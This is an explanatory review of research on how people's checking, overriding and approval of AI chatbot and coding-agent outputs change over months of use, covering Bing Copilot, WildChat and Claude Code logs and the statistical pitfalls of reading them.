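# Measuring How People's Checking of AI Answers Changes Over Months of Use

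## What counts as checking an AI answer, and how logs record it

People who use chatbots, AI search, writing tools or coding agents (programs that write and run code on a user's instructions) can check the output before they rely on it, and can edit it or throw it away. How often they do these things may change as they get used to the tool. Researchers have begun to measure that change, mostly from usage logs, which are a company's records of messages, clicks and approvals. The change matters because AI tools still make mistakes, and the person reading the output is often the last one who can catch them.

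In her first week of using a chatbot at work, a woman might ask it about the rules for parental leave, open two of the pages it cites, ask whether it is sure, and rewrite half of its summary before sending it to a colleague. In her sixth month, she might ask a similar question, read the answer, copy it and close the window. A log would hold four possible signs of checking from the first session and none from the second. It would not show whether she had stopped caring, checked the answer against what she now knew about the leave rules, looked up the official page on her phone, or noticed that the chatbot had improved.

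### Checking, overriding and catching

Checking, or verification, is anything a person does to find out whether an AI output is right before relying on it. It may leave no trace on a screen, since *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) counts comparing the output with one's own knowledge of the subject as well as searching outside sources. Overriding, as distinct from checking, means rejecting, replacing or interrupting what the AI proposed or was doing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly separates monitoring, which concerns what the overseer knows, from intervention, which concerns the power to stop or modify the system.

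Checking an AI answer and asking for changes to it can reflect different attitudes. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable correlation between trusting the chatbot and double-checking it (r = 0.01). Asking for a better version, correcting the chatbot and wanting to approve its actions all correlated weakly with trust (r = 0.19 to 0.23), though a rank-based test did not confirm these correlations. These three behaviors also correlated more strongly with satisfaction than double-checking did. A researcher who measures caution by adding up edits, corrections and checks may therefore be including some behavior that reflects enthusiasm.

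Two rates recur in the evidence. The checking rate is the share of AI outputs that a person checks. The catch rate is the share of all wrong or dangerous outputs, checked or not, that the person notices and stops. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. A new user checks 50 at random, including about five of the wrong ones, and spots four errors. The checking rate is 50% and the catch rate is 40%. Six months later, the same user checks only 20 of 100 answers but picks the ones that look doubtful. These include six of the 10 errors, and the user spots five, so the checking rate has fallen to 20% and the catch rate has risen to 50%. The checking rate can also rise while the catch rate falls, if the user glances at every answer but takes in little.

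*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found in a laboratory study that people can check an AI agent's code and still miss its defects. Thirty-six people each did six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the visible tests but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had done some checking, but it was too generic to expose the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

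A catch rate on its own can also flatter a person who rejects everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's work with AI, treats checking as signal detection, and pairs the hit rate $H$ (the share of errors a person corrects) with the false-alarm rate $FA$ (the share of true statements the person wrongly changes). Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is

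$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The person's reluctance to object is $c = -\frac{1}{2}[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)]$. Someone who corrects 80% of errors and spoils 20% of true statements has a $d'$ of about 1.7 and a $c$ of zero. With 50% and 5%, $d'$ is still about 1.6, but $c$ has risen to 0.8. If these were one person's scores in the first week and the sixth month, the catch rate would have dropped by 30 points with hardly any loss of discernment. The person would simply have come to need more convincing before objecting.

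### When checking less makes sense

A check takes a few minutes whatever it finds, and it helps only when the output is wrong. If a chatbot's errors fall from one answer in ten to one in a hundred, a person checking at random must do ten times as many checks for each error found. Checking less is then reasonable, at least where an error would do little damage. Similarly, under the signal-detection account, a person should want stronger evidence before changing an answer when errors are rarer, and weaker evidence when a missed error would do more harm. But if the error rate has not changed, the same reduction in checking raises the number of undetected errors per 100 outputs.

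Users learn an AI tool's error rate mainly by checking its answers. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described examining the AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." That judgement may have been sound at the time, but someone who has stopped checking will find it hard to notice when the tool gets worse or when the work shifts to tasks it does poorly.

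Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings because there are too many, most of them needless. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of AI code review, cites two older findings that help distinguish the two. Attention declines over long periods of monitoring, and people respond less to alarms after repeated false ones (the cry-wolf effect). In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) model increasing automation bias and increasing alert fatigue as separate ways of adapting, along with a healthier one, calibrated reliance, in which people gradually learn when the advice is worth following.

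In a hospital, automation bias and alert fatigue are easy to tell apart, because a doctor with automation bias follows the software too much and a doctor with alert fatigue ignores it. When a coding agent asks permission before each action, both can lead a programmer to click "approve". One programmer approves because they trust the agent, another because the last forty requests were harmless and the forty-first looks like them. Sending fewer requests might restore the second programmer's attention, but it would do little for the first.

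### The traces that stand in for checking

Logs don't record checking directly, so researchers have to choose a recorded action that approximates it. In AI search, the obvious choice is a click on a cited source. Counting these clicks includes people who only want to learn more about the subject and misses anyone who checks another way. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, and used a browser extension to record the pages they opened. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened came from links the chatbot supplied, so a log of clicks on its citations would have missed nearly all of that reading. The share might be larger in ordinary use, because the study put a button beside the chatbot that opened a Google search for the question. Opening more non-AI pages did not predict more accurate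 answers from participants, so even a complete record of page visits would be a poor guide to how often people catch wrong answers.

For AI-written drafts, researchers can compute the share of words changed between the draft and the version the person signs or sends. This measure counts edits that test no facts, such as replacing "commence" with "start", and misses line-by-line checks that find nothing wrong, because those leave no edits.

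Many coding agents ask the user to approve or reject an action before they take it, unless the user has switched on auto-approve. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions or requests that a person approves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, in which case counting each click as a review would overstate the checking. But most of the commands are probably safe and routine, so a user who read each one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Treating approvals as unexamined would miss that user's checking. Some of the rejected plans may also have been sound ones that the user didn't like.

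The number of interruptions is an imperfect measure of checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests they were watching. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in another 7%, the user had already received enough help. Using the number of interruptions to measure oversight would count all of these cases but miss people who watch closely and see nothing to stop, and people who review the result after the agent finishes.

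In a chatbot's log, the nearest equivalent to checking is a follow-up message that questions an answer. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) classified 9,830 conversations with several exchanges, all from one week in January 2026, and found that people built on or refined earlier replies in 85.7% of them. Much of that is ordinary work on a text that doesn't question any facts, so counting all follow-ups overstates checking. People were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations that produced a document, an app or code. But Anthropic points out that users may compare an answer with what they already know or run the code elsewhere, which the chat doesn't record. One week of data can give a baseline for these behaviours but can't show a trend.

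Researchers can also ask people how much they check. In Pyae's survey, 67% agreed that they double-check before acting, and only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. Respondents to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of accuracy indicators for chatbots, rated their own double-checking only slightly above the middle of the scale. In the browser records of Yazan and colleagues, 63 of 199 people opened no non-AI page for any of the six questions. The people and tasks differed, so the gap does not measure exaggeration, although people do like to appear careful. Self-reports can also miss checks that people make while reading and don't think of as checks. They are more useful when the same person answers repeatedly. In the coding experiment of Dissanayake and colleagues, the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough,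 on a five-point scale, on the one they caught. Differences between people's ratings were not reliably related to how much checking they actually did.

Planted errors are known mistakes or dangers that researchers insert to see whether people catch them. They come closest to measuring the catch rate. The usual worry is that people behave better when tested. Anthropic ran such a test with paid testers who knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this could have made them more vigilant. A tester can also stop a planted error without checking, by rejecting things indiscriminately. Someone who checks carefully but misreads the evidence scores the same as someone who never checked. People working on a stranger's code, with nothing of their own to lose, may also take less care than they would at work.

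Most of these traces require a person to do something, but pauses may also be part of checking. In the coding experiment, participants went without typing for 62% of their time on the silent defects they caught, compared with 43% on those they missed. They were probably reading and thinking during these pauses, which a keystroke log records only as gaps.

### How people say they decide what to check

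In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers, from doctoral students upwards, spend half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a chatbot. They thought aloud as they worked, then answered questions about what they had done. The researchers did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

All 16 participants drew on what they already knew. They might go to the source if an answer conflicted with that knowledge, and a familiar name or concept could reassure them. People new to a subject often did not check at all. People who asked for a summary of a paper they knew would check parts of it, but they often accepted the summary of an unfamiliar paper without checking it. Effort also mattered, and six participants accepted inaccuracies they had noticed. One saw that the chatbot had named the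 wrong version of an AI model and let it pass because "it amounts to the same thing", but still checked where the paper's data came from because that was the purpose of the exercise. In a log, the error this participant tolerated would look the same as an error nobody noticed.

Six participants put off checking until they came to use the material in a thesis or paper. Visani Scozzi and colleagues remark that this moment may never come. If it does, the participants will probably check in a library database weeks later, and the chatbot's logs won't record it. Another participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, checked one against the source, found it accurate and did not check the next two. This change happened within minutes, and longer studies look for the same kind of change over months. A sample of sixteen is too small to show how common any of this is, and the observers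 could not see most of the quick decisions to skip a check, even though the participants talked as they worked.

The survey by Ryser and colleagues covered more people in less depth. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they put mostly open questions to 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of these users, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter described adjusting their checks to the consequences of a mistake. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Others checked when an answer seemed strange or unclear.

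There is some reason to doubt the 38%, because some of those who claimed to verify everything also admitted to relying on AI summaries uncritically. The survey also included an example of a chatbot's fabrication, which shook the confidence of at least two respondents as they answered. The rules people describe for when they check are more believable than the frequencies they report, partly because interviewees described similar rules. These rules also affect how logs should be read, since someone who decides whether to check based on the stakes will check less in a month of trivial work. People who rely on gut feeling need errors to look odd, so they will miss more of them if a better model's remaining errors are the plausible ones.

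### Five things that can bend the curve

A company's log may show the checking rate falling over a year. One possible cause is habituation, a change in a person's behaviour caused by repeated exposure to the tool, which Wang and Baiocchi define with the algorithm held fixed. If habituation is the cause, checking should vary with tenure, the time or number of sessions that a person has used the tool, rather than with the calendar date.

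People may also correct an AI less over time because it has improved and makes fewer mistakes. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have checked less carefully, or the agent may have needed less help, and we can't tell which from these two figures.

The group being averaged may also have changed. This composition effect can be large because checking seems to vary so much between people. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 participants opened non-AI pages for all six questions and 63 for none. In those two groups combined, 57% are checkers. If half of the checkers stopped using the chatbot, the figure would fall to 39% even if nobody's checking habits changed. Studies of long-term users have a form of this problem called survivorship bias, because they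 include only people who kept using the tool. Regular chatbot users in Yazan and colleagues' experiment trusted chatbots more, which could mean that use builds trust or that people who distrust chatbots stop using them.

A change in tasks has a similar effect, even when the users stay the same. The longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew for months, then shortened somewhat from mid-January 2026. Anthropic suspected that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work, and that growth in the user base, which had doubled by mid-February, had also changed the mix.

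The last cause is a changed product default. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions, and the user sees far fewer approval prompts. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. For everyone else, most approvals and rejections disappear from the log from that date, however they had responded to prompts before.

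## Six months of Bing Copilot conversations

Separating habituation from a composition effect requires records that follow the same people over time. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used such records for 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, from April to September 2024. They studied habits of use, such as how people wrote to the chatbot and what they wanted from it, but did not measure checking. Their results are still relevant because they show that the average changed about three times as much as individuals did over the same six months.

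### Whom they followed and what they counted

Microsoft's data did not label a user's first conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore took conversations in the English-language interface from January 2024 onwards and dropped everyone who had used Copilot before April 1, assuming that anyone who first appeared after those three months was probably new. Microsoft identified people by account logins and cookies, so an existing user who cleared their cookies could look like a beginner. Someone who had already used ChatGPT for a year could also look like a beginner.

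Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a last group with 50 or more. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained hardly any frequent users. The researchers called people light users if they were active on 1 to 10 days, middle users on 11 to 25 and heavy users on 26 or more. Heavy users make up about half of the sample, which contains 812,650 conversations. To track Copilot's users as a whole, the researchers separately drew about 1,000 conversations from each day, 175,061 in all.

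The study measured messages per conversation, conversations per day, and average sentence length, which it used as a proxy for the complexity of the writing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each conversation by purpose (nine categories, such as looking up a fact or generating text) and by subject (30 categories). It also assessed whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. The model's instructions mentioned explicit positive or negative feedback from the user, which is the closest the study came to measuring whether people checked answers, but the results don't include feedback.

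The researchers then numbered each person's active days from the first, divided them into quarters, and compared the person's last quarter with their first. This comparison therefore measures time by how many days each person had used Copilot.

### Small changes in people, larger ones in the average

Over their time with Copilot, people's messages became 6 to 10% more complex, and task completion rose by 0 to 2%. The clearest individual change was a drop of roughly 10 to 30% in the number of different purposes and subjects per quarter. People seem to have tried various things early on and kept the ones they liked.

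The population changed more. Simple fact lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Some trends ran in opposite directions. For example, the number of messages per conversation rose to about one and a half times its initial level across the population, but fell among middle users as they kept using Copilot.

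Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. For example, heavy users completed 19.3 percentage points more of their summarizing tasks, and they used Copilot more for programming and professional writing. Heavy users already differed from light users in their first days, so not all of the gap came from practice.

This is a reason to be cautious when comparing new and experienced users. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that long-standing users of Claude attempt higher-value tasks and more often get successful responses, and presented this as evidence of learning. It may well be, since the models were newer than Bing Copilot's and the product was different. But the same gap would appear if people who got poor results had stopped using Claude.

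### How an average moves while nobody changes

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in April, and each checks 40% of its answers. Starting in May, 500 new people join each month, and each checks 20%. Nobody leaves, everyone gets the same number of answers, and nobody's habits change.

| Month | Early users (check 40%) | Newcomers (check 20%) | Overall checking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1,000 | 0 | 40% |
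| May | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| June | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
| September | 1,000 | 2,500 | 26% |

The overall rate has fallen by more than a third. In general, if group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the answers and checks a share $r_g$ of them, the overall rate is $R = \sum_g w_g r_g$, and its change between two dates is

$$\Delta R = \sum_g \bar{w}_g\,\Delta r_g + \sum_g \bar{r}_g\,\Delta w_g,$$

where the bars mean the average of the two dates. The first sum is change in behavior within the groups and the second is composition. In the example the first sum is zero.

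A change in the mix of users can also hide a real decline in checking. If the newcomers check 50% of answers, and the early users' rate falls from 40% to 30% by September, the overall rate still rises from 40% to 44%.

Hicke and Tomlinson checked whether something like this had happened at Copilot. They grouped people who were active on only one to four days by when they had started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in the same direction as the population trends. A product change might also have caused this difference, but it would have reached existing users too, and their behavior barely changed.

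The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The population sample also excluded everyone active before April, so it held only apparent newcomers at the beginning of April but included the heavy users who had stayed by September. Those users would pull the average toward heavy-user behavior even if later newcomers behaved just like earlier ones. Restricting the comparison to people with one to four active days avoids most of this problem, but the data stop on September 30. Someone who started in mid-September and had four active days by then might still have become a heavy user, while someone who started in April and had only four had not become one in six months. These problems don't affect the finding that individuals changed little.

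Without records of individuals, a researcher can only guess whether people changed their habits or the mix of users changed. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that spelled out the requested action was 14.9 percentage points lower in the later sample. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have updated their idea of what the system can work out for itself. That may be right, but an influx of new users who write terser prompts would produce the same difference between two samples of this kind.

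### How far to trust the flat lines

Task completion is the least reliable measure in the Copilot study. Hicke and Tomlinson each labeled a sample of 300 WildChat conversations, skipping some that were not in English, without seeing the model's labels. They agreed on 62%, but would have agreed on about 49% by chance, given how often each of them used each label. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Many disagreements were over conversations with no real task, such as those where the user wrote only "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help. One annotator labeled these completed and the other did not. The researchers came to treat completion as a sign of how concrete the user's request was.

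Labeling errors usually shrink a measured change. If the classifier marks 90% of completed tasks as completed, but also 40% of uncompleted ones, a true rise of four points will show up as two. The 0 to 2% figure for individuals may therefore be too low. However, the population figures came from the same classifier, so the ratio of individual to population change is more reliable than either number. Sentence length, which can be measured without a classifier, also changed much less within individuals than across the population.

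Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that an average over individuals can also hide changes that cancel out. If half of a chatbot's users began checking answers less often and the other half more often, the mean checking rate might not change.

### WildChat and its unusual users

Outside researchers can't inspect Microsoft's logs, so Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. WildChat's users got free access to the models through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in return for letting researchers publish their chats. As with Copilot, individuals mostly changed less than the population, but the details often differed. For example, light and middle users of WildChat broadened their range of tasks over time, while Copilot's users narrowed theirs.

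WildChat's users are not typical. Even its light users devoted 21.6% of their conversations to creative writing and 14.5% to programming, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for Copilot's light users. WildChat's conversations as a whole are most like those of Copilot's heavy users in purpose and subject. About 39% of the full collection consists of prompts built on templates that each recur at least 100 times, rather than ordinary conversation. One template, used about 200,000 times, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a game's group chat. Most of the common templates appeared in bursts after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only the earlier data.

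Following individuals in WildChat is harder still, because it identifies them only by a scrambled IP address. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that one person may appear under several addresses and several people may share one. A user whose address changes every month would look like a series of beginners. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.6 million users in WildChat, nearly 95% of whom had a single conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These people also knew others might read their chats, which could have changed what they wrote.

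### Wording settles within a few sessions

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, used WildChat to study how individuals phrase their requests. They took the opening messages of about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users and separated the task ("a story about a dragon") from the wording around it ("Please write me..."). For the 2,032 most persistent users, they then counted how many distinct kinds of each had appeared by the $i$-th session. The averages closely fit

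$$N_{\text{tasks}} \approx 0.645\,i + 0.898, \qquad N_{\text{wordings}} \approx 1.004\,\ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450.$$

These formulas give about four kinds of task and two kinds of wording by the fifth session, and nearly 14 kinds of task but only three or four of wording by the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, the growing similarity between neighboring messages largely disappeared, so it reflects change over time. Users did not converge on a common style.

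People also tended to keep using phrases from their early sessions. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues call this priming, and they fitted a model that gives each person their own baseline. But the model can't fully separate an early habit from a polite temperament, because whether someone wrote "please" early on is also fixed for each person. The researchers say their data can't support causal claims.

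Settled habits could change again. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first messages to the new model differed more from their last messages to the old one than those last messages differed from each other. These people chose to switch, and some may have done so because they had new kinds of work.

### Do checking habits also form early?

If checking follows the same course, most of the change happens in the first few sessions. A study that recruits people in their second month would then see no further change and might wrongly conclude that familiarity has no effect. A change this quick is at least possible, since one researcher in the think-aloud study described earlier stopped verifying quotations after finding one accurate.

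Checking may not settle as early as wording did. Wording a message takes almost no effort, and a chatbot will give a passable answer to nearly any phrasing, so users learn little from the results and have little reason to change. Checking an answer takes time and teaches the user something, so an embarrassing mistake in month four could change a habit that had seemed settled. People's tasks also kept multiplying long after their wording had settled, and tasks affect how much people check. Zhu and colleagues looked only at opening messages, which people write before there is any answer to check. The early settling of wording is a good reason to record people's first sessions carefully, but it is weak evidence about how checking changes afterwards.

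### Signs of checking in a chat log

Data for a better test already exist. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to label 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, drawn from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. A reply counted as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), as challenging if it disputed the answer or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user just carried on. Among replies to checkable claims or recommendations, 28.7% were checks or challenges. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

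Anthropic found lower rates in its January 2026 sample, where users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations and questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8%. The two studies' definitions and units differ too much to compare the rates directly.

A repeated question may also be a sign that the user doubts the first answer, or only that they phrased the question badly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labeled users' reactions message by message and found that negative feedback was common later in conversations. This finding covers minutes within a conversation, so it is weak evidence of how checking changes over months of use.

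Biswas and Lin's data also show the composition effect on a small scale. After a check or challenge, the user's next relevant reply was 25.5 percentage points more likely to be another check or challenge. When the researchers compared replies only within the same conversation, this difference nearly disappeared in most of their estimates, although it was a few points in the longest conversations. Some conversations contain a lot of doubt throughout, and these are more common in technical help than in writing. A user who moves from debugging to drafting emails would therefore probably appear to check less.

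Their method would need care if someone applied it over months, because it counts only answers that get a reply. The woman in the parental-leave example, who by her sixth month copies the answer and closes the window, would drop out of the calculation. Requests for sources might also fall because newer chatbots supply links without being asked.

No published study appears to have tracked these signs in the same people over months of ordinary chatbot use. Data on coding agents show how use varies with experience, from users' first sessions to their 750th. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) coded how people questioned an AI over a month, but only on assigned headline tasks. Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones, but survivorship bias could distort that comparison.

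Donated chat histories look more promising. Karnam and colleagues collected the full ChatGPT records of 300 people, active for an average of 714 days. The share of conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from the model rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This doesn't necessarily show that people checked less, because the newer model made more suggestions and a user can follow a suggestion to continue without accepting a claim unchecked. The researchers also plotted the change by calendar date. But someone could label the same histories for checks and challenges and align them by each person's first conversation.

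The people missing from such a sample would still be a problem, since Karnam and colleagues accepted only donors with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the donated logs of 36 undergraduates and found that revising prompts, showing frustration and asking for clarification all predicted giving up the tool. If people who push back tend to leave, the long-term users who remain will look more accepting than beginners. The bias might also run the other way, because apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would come back the following week, and chatbots mostly apologize when someone has told them they are wrong.

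## Claude Code users from their first sessions to their 750th

Anthropic has published average override rates for its coding agent, Claude Code, for people in their first sessions and for people with hundreds of sessions. The chatbot studies lack this comparison. The two averages come from partly different people, and they cover approvals and interruptions, so they don't show whether anyone checked the code.

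### One turn, and two ways to supervise it

A turn begins when the user sends an instruction, such as "fix the login bug". The agent then reads files, edits code, runs commands and looks at the results. The turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

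Users can supervise this work by approving each action beforehand. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before every change to a file and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a person using this setting can't start a large task and walk away. Users can instead switch on auto-approve, watch the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

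Developers also supervise the agent before and after it runs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described listing things the agent may not do and planning the work with it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also counts reviewing the finished work as oversight. A person who turns off approvals may compensate by reading the final code more closely.

### How Anthropic counted experience

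*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic on February 18, 2026, uses all interactive Claude Code sessions of people who signed up after September 19, 2025. It measures tenure by the number of sessions a person had run. Because of the sign-up rule, the data include everyone's first session, whereas the Copilot researchers had to guess who was new. But as in the Copilot data, people who had used rival tools still count as beginners.

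Only five months passed between the sign-up date and publication, so a person had to run about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750. The far end of the curve therefore describes very intensive users. They reached that point late in the period, while people's first sessions were spread across all of it. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November, so the most experienced users were on average working with better models than the beginners were.

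Anthropic smoothed the curves with LOWESS, which estimates each point from the nearest 15% of the data and gives the closest data the most weight. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so going from 10 to 20 sessions takes up as much space as going from 375 to 750. Anthropic reads the gradual rise in auto-approve as "a steady accumulation of trust". But auto-approve is a setting, and the average can rise gradually even if each person switched it on abruptly, one at session 30 and another at session 300. Smoothing makes such jumps even harder to see.

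### Both rates roughly double

Only two of the study's main figures compare people by tenure. The other two follow the calendar.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) | Tenure |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) | Tenure |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) | Calendar |
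| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) | Calendar |

Anthropic thinks the first two rows reflect a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". They may also have developed better instincts for when to intervene, it says. Anthropic sees a similar pattern on its developer platform, where a human is involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It can't measure how long people have used that platform, so the link to experience there is a guess.

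Anthropic concludes from this that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That could be true even if the monitoring explanation is wrong, since approving every action may be a poor safeguard whatever experienced users do instead. But if experienced users have mostly stopped looking, removing the approvals would leave less human oversight than Anthropic suggests.

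The calendar figures are weak evidence about this. Turns above the 99.9th percentile are only one in a thousand, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout. Because the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. Daily improvements to the product could also produce a smooth rise.

The decline in staff interventions continued an older trend. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compared staff transcripts from February and August 2025. Human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the longest run of actions without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2, although the tasks had become harder. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. As with the later decline, better models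 may explain part of the change.

### Why people interrupt

Anthropic's classification of 500,000 interruptions gives the reasons for all users together, without dividing them by tenure.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
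| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |
| Reasons Anthropic did not list | 32% |

Corrections are the best evidence of monitoring, but some may come from people who remembered a missing detail just after sending the instruction and hadn't looked at the agent's work. The unlisted reasons might include other kinds of checking.

If the share of interruptions that are corrections is the same at every level of experience, people interrupt to correct the agent in 1.6% of turns at 10 sessions and 2.9% later on. But experienced users might instead interrupt more because they lose patience with a slow agent sooner, in which case corrections may not have risen at all. Anthropic could find out by splitting its table by level of experience.

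### Five percent of what?

A turn can last ten seconds or an hour, but each counts equally in an interruption rate per turn. Suppose a beginner's turns last one minute each and the beginner interrupts 5% of them, making five interruptions in 100 minutes of work. An experienced user whose turns last 1.8 minutes and who interrupts 9% of them makes nine interruptions in 180 minutes, the same rate per minute.

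More generally, if a person interrupts at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per minute, the share of turns of length $L$ that they interrupt is

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda L} \approx \lambda L,$$

where the approximation holds for small shares. Turns a little over 1.8 times as long would therefore account for the entire rise from 5% to 9%, with no change in how readily people step in.

Anthropic's post doesn't break turn length down by how experienced users are. The stable median for all users doesn't rule out longer turns among experienced ones, because new users kept arriving and could have held the median down. Auto-approve may also shorten turns by removing the wait for approval, which would make interruptions per minute misleading. Interruptions per action may be a better measure, because oversight depends on how much the agent does between interruptions.

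The later expertise report gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Each instruction set off about five actions in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. If beginners and experienced users differed by that much, interrupting 5% of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions for beginners, and interrupting 9% would mean 0.75 for experienced users, a drop of a quarter. However, Anthropic rated how well people knew the task, and novices at a task are not necessarily new to Claude Code. After it adjusted for the kind of work, the model and several other factors, experts' instructions set off only about 40% more actions than novices' did. With that smaller gap between beginners and experienced users, interruptions per action would have risen by more than a quarter.

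Harder tasks could also raise the interruption rate, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose everyone interrupts 4% of turns on easy tasks and 14% on hard ones. If hard tasks make up 10% of a person's turns at first and 50% later, that person's overall rate rises from 5% to 9%. Following individuals over time would not remove this composition effect unless the researcher also compared similar tasks.

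Users who switch to auto-approve can no longer object by rejecting permission requests. Users reject about 3% of these requests, so they would reject at least one in about 11% of turns with four requests. A user who no longer sees the requests, and interrupts 9% of turns instead of 5%, could be overriding the agent less often in total, unless Anthropic already counts rejections as interruptions.

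### Who reaches 750 sessions

The auto-approve curve could rise without anyone changing their settings. Suppose 20% of new users auto-approve everything, 80% never do, and nobody switches. If the auto-approvers are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the people who get there. That difference is large but plausible. People who don't have to answer permission requests can more easily run several sessions at once, so they accumulate sessions faster. People who found the requests tedious but never changed the setting may have stopped using the product.

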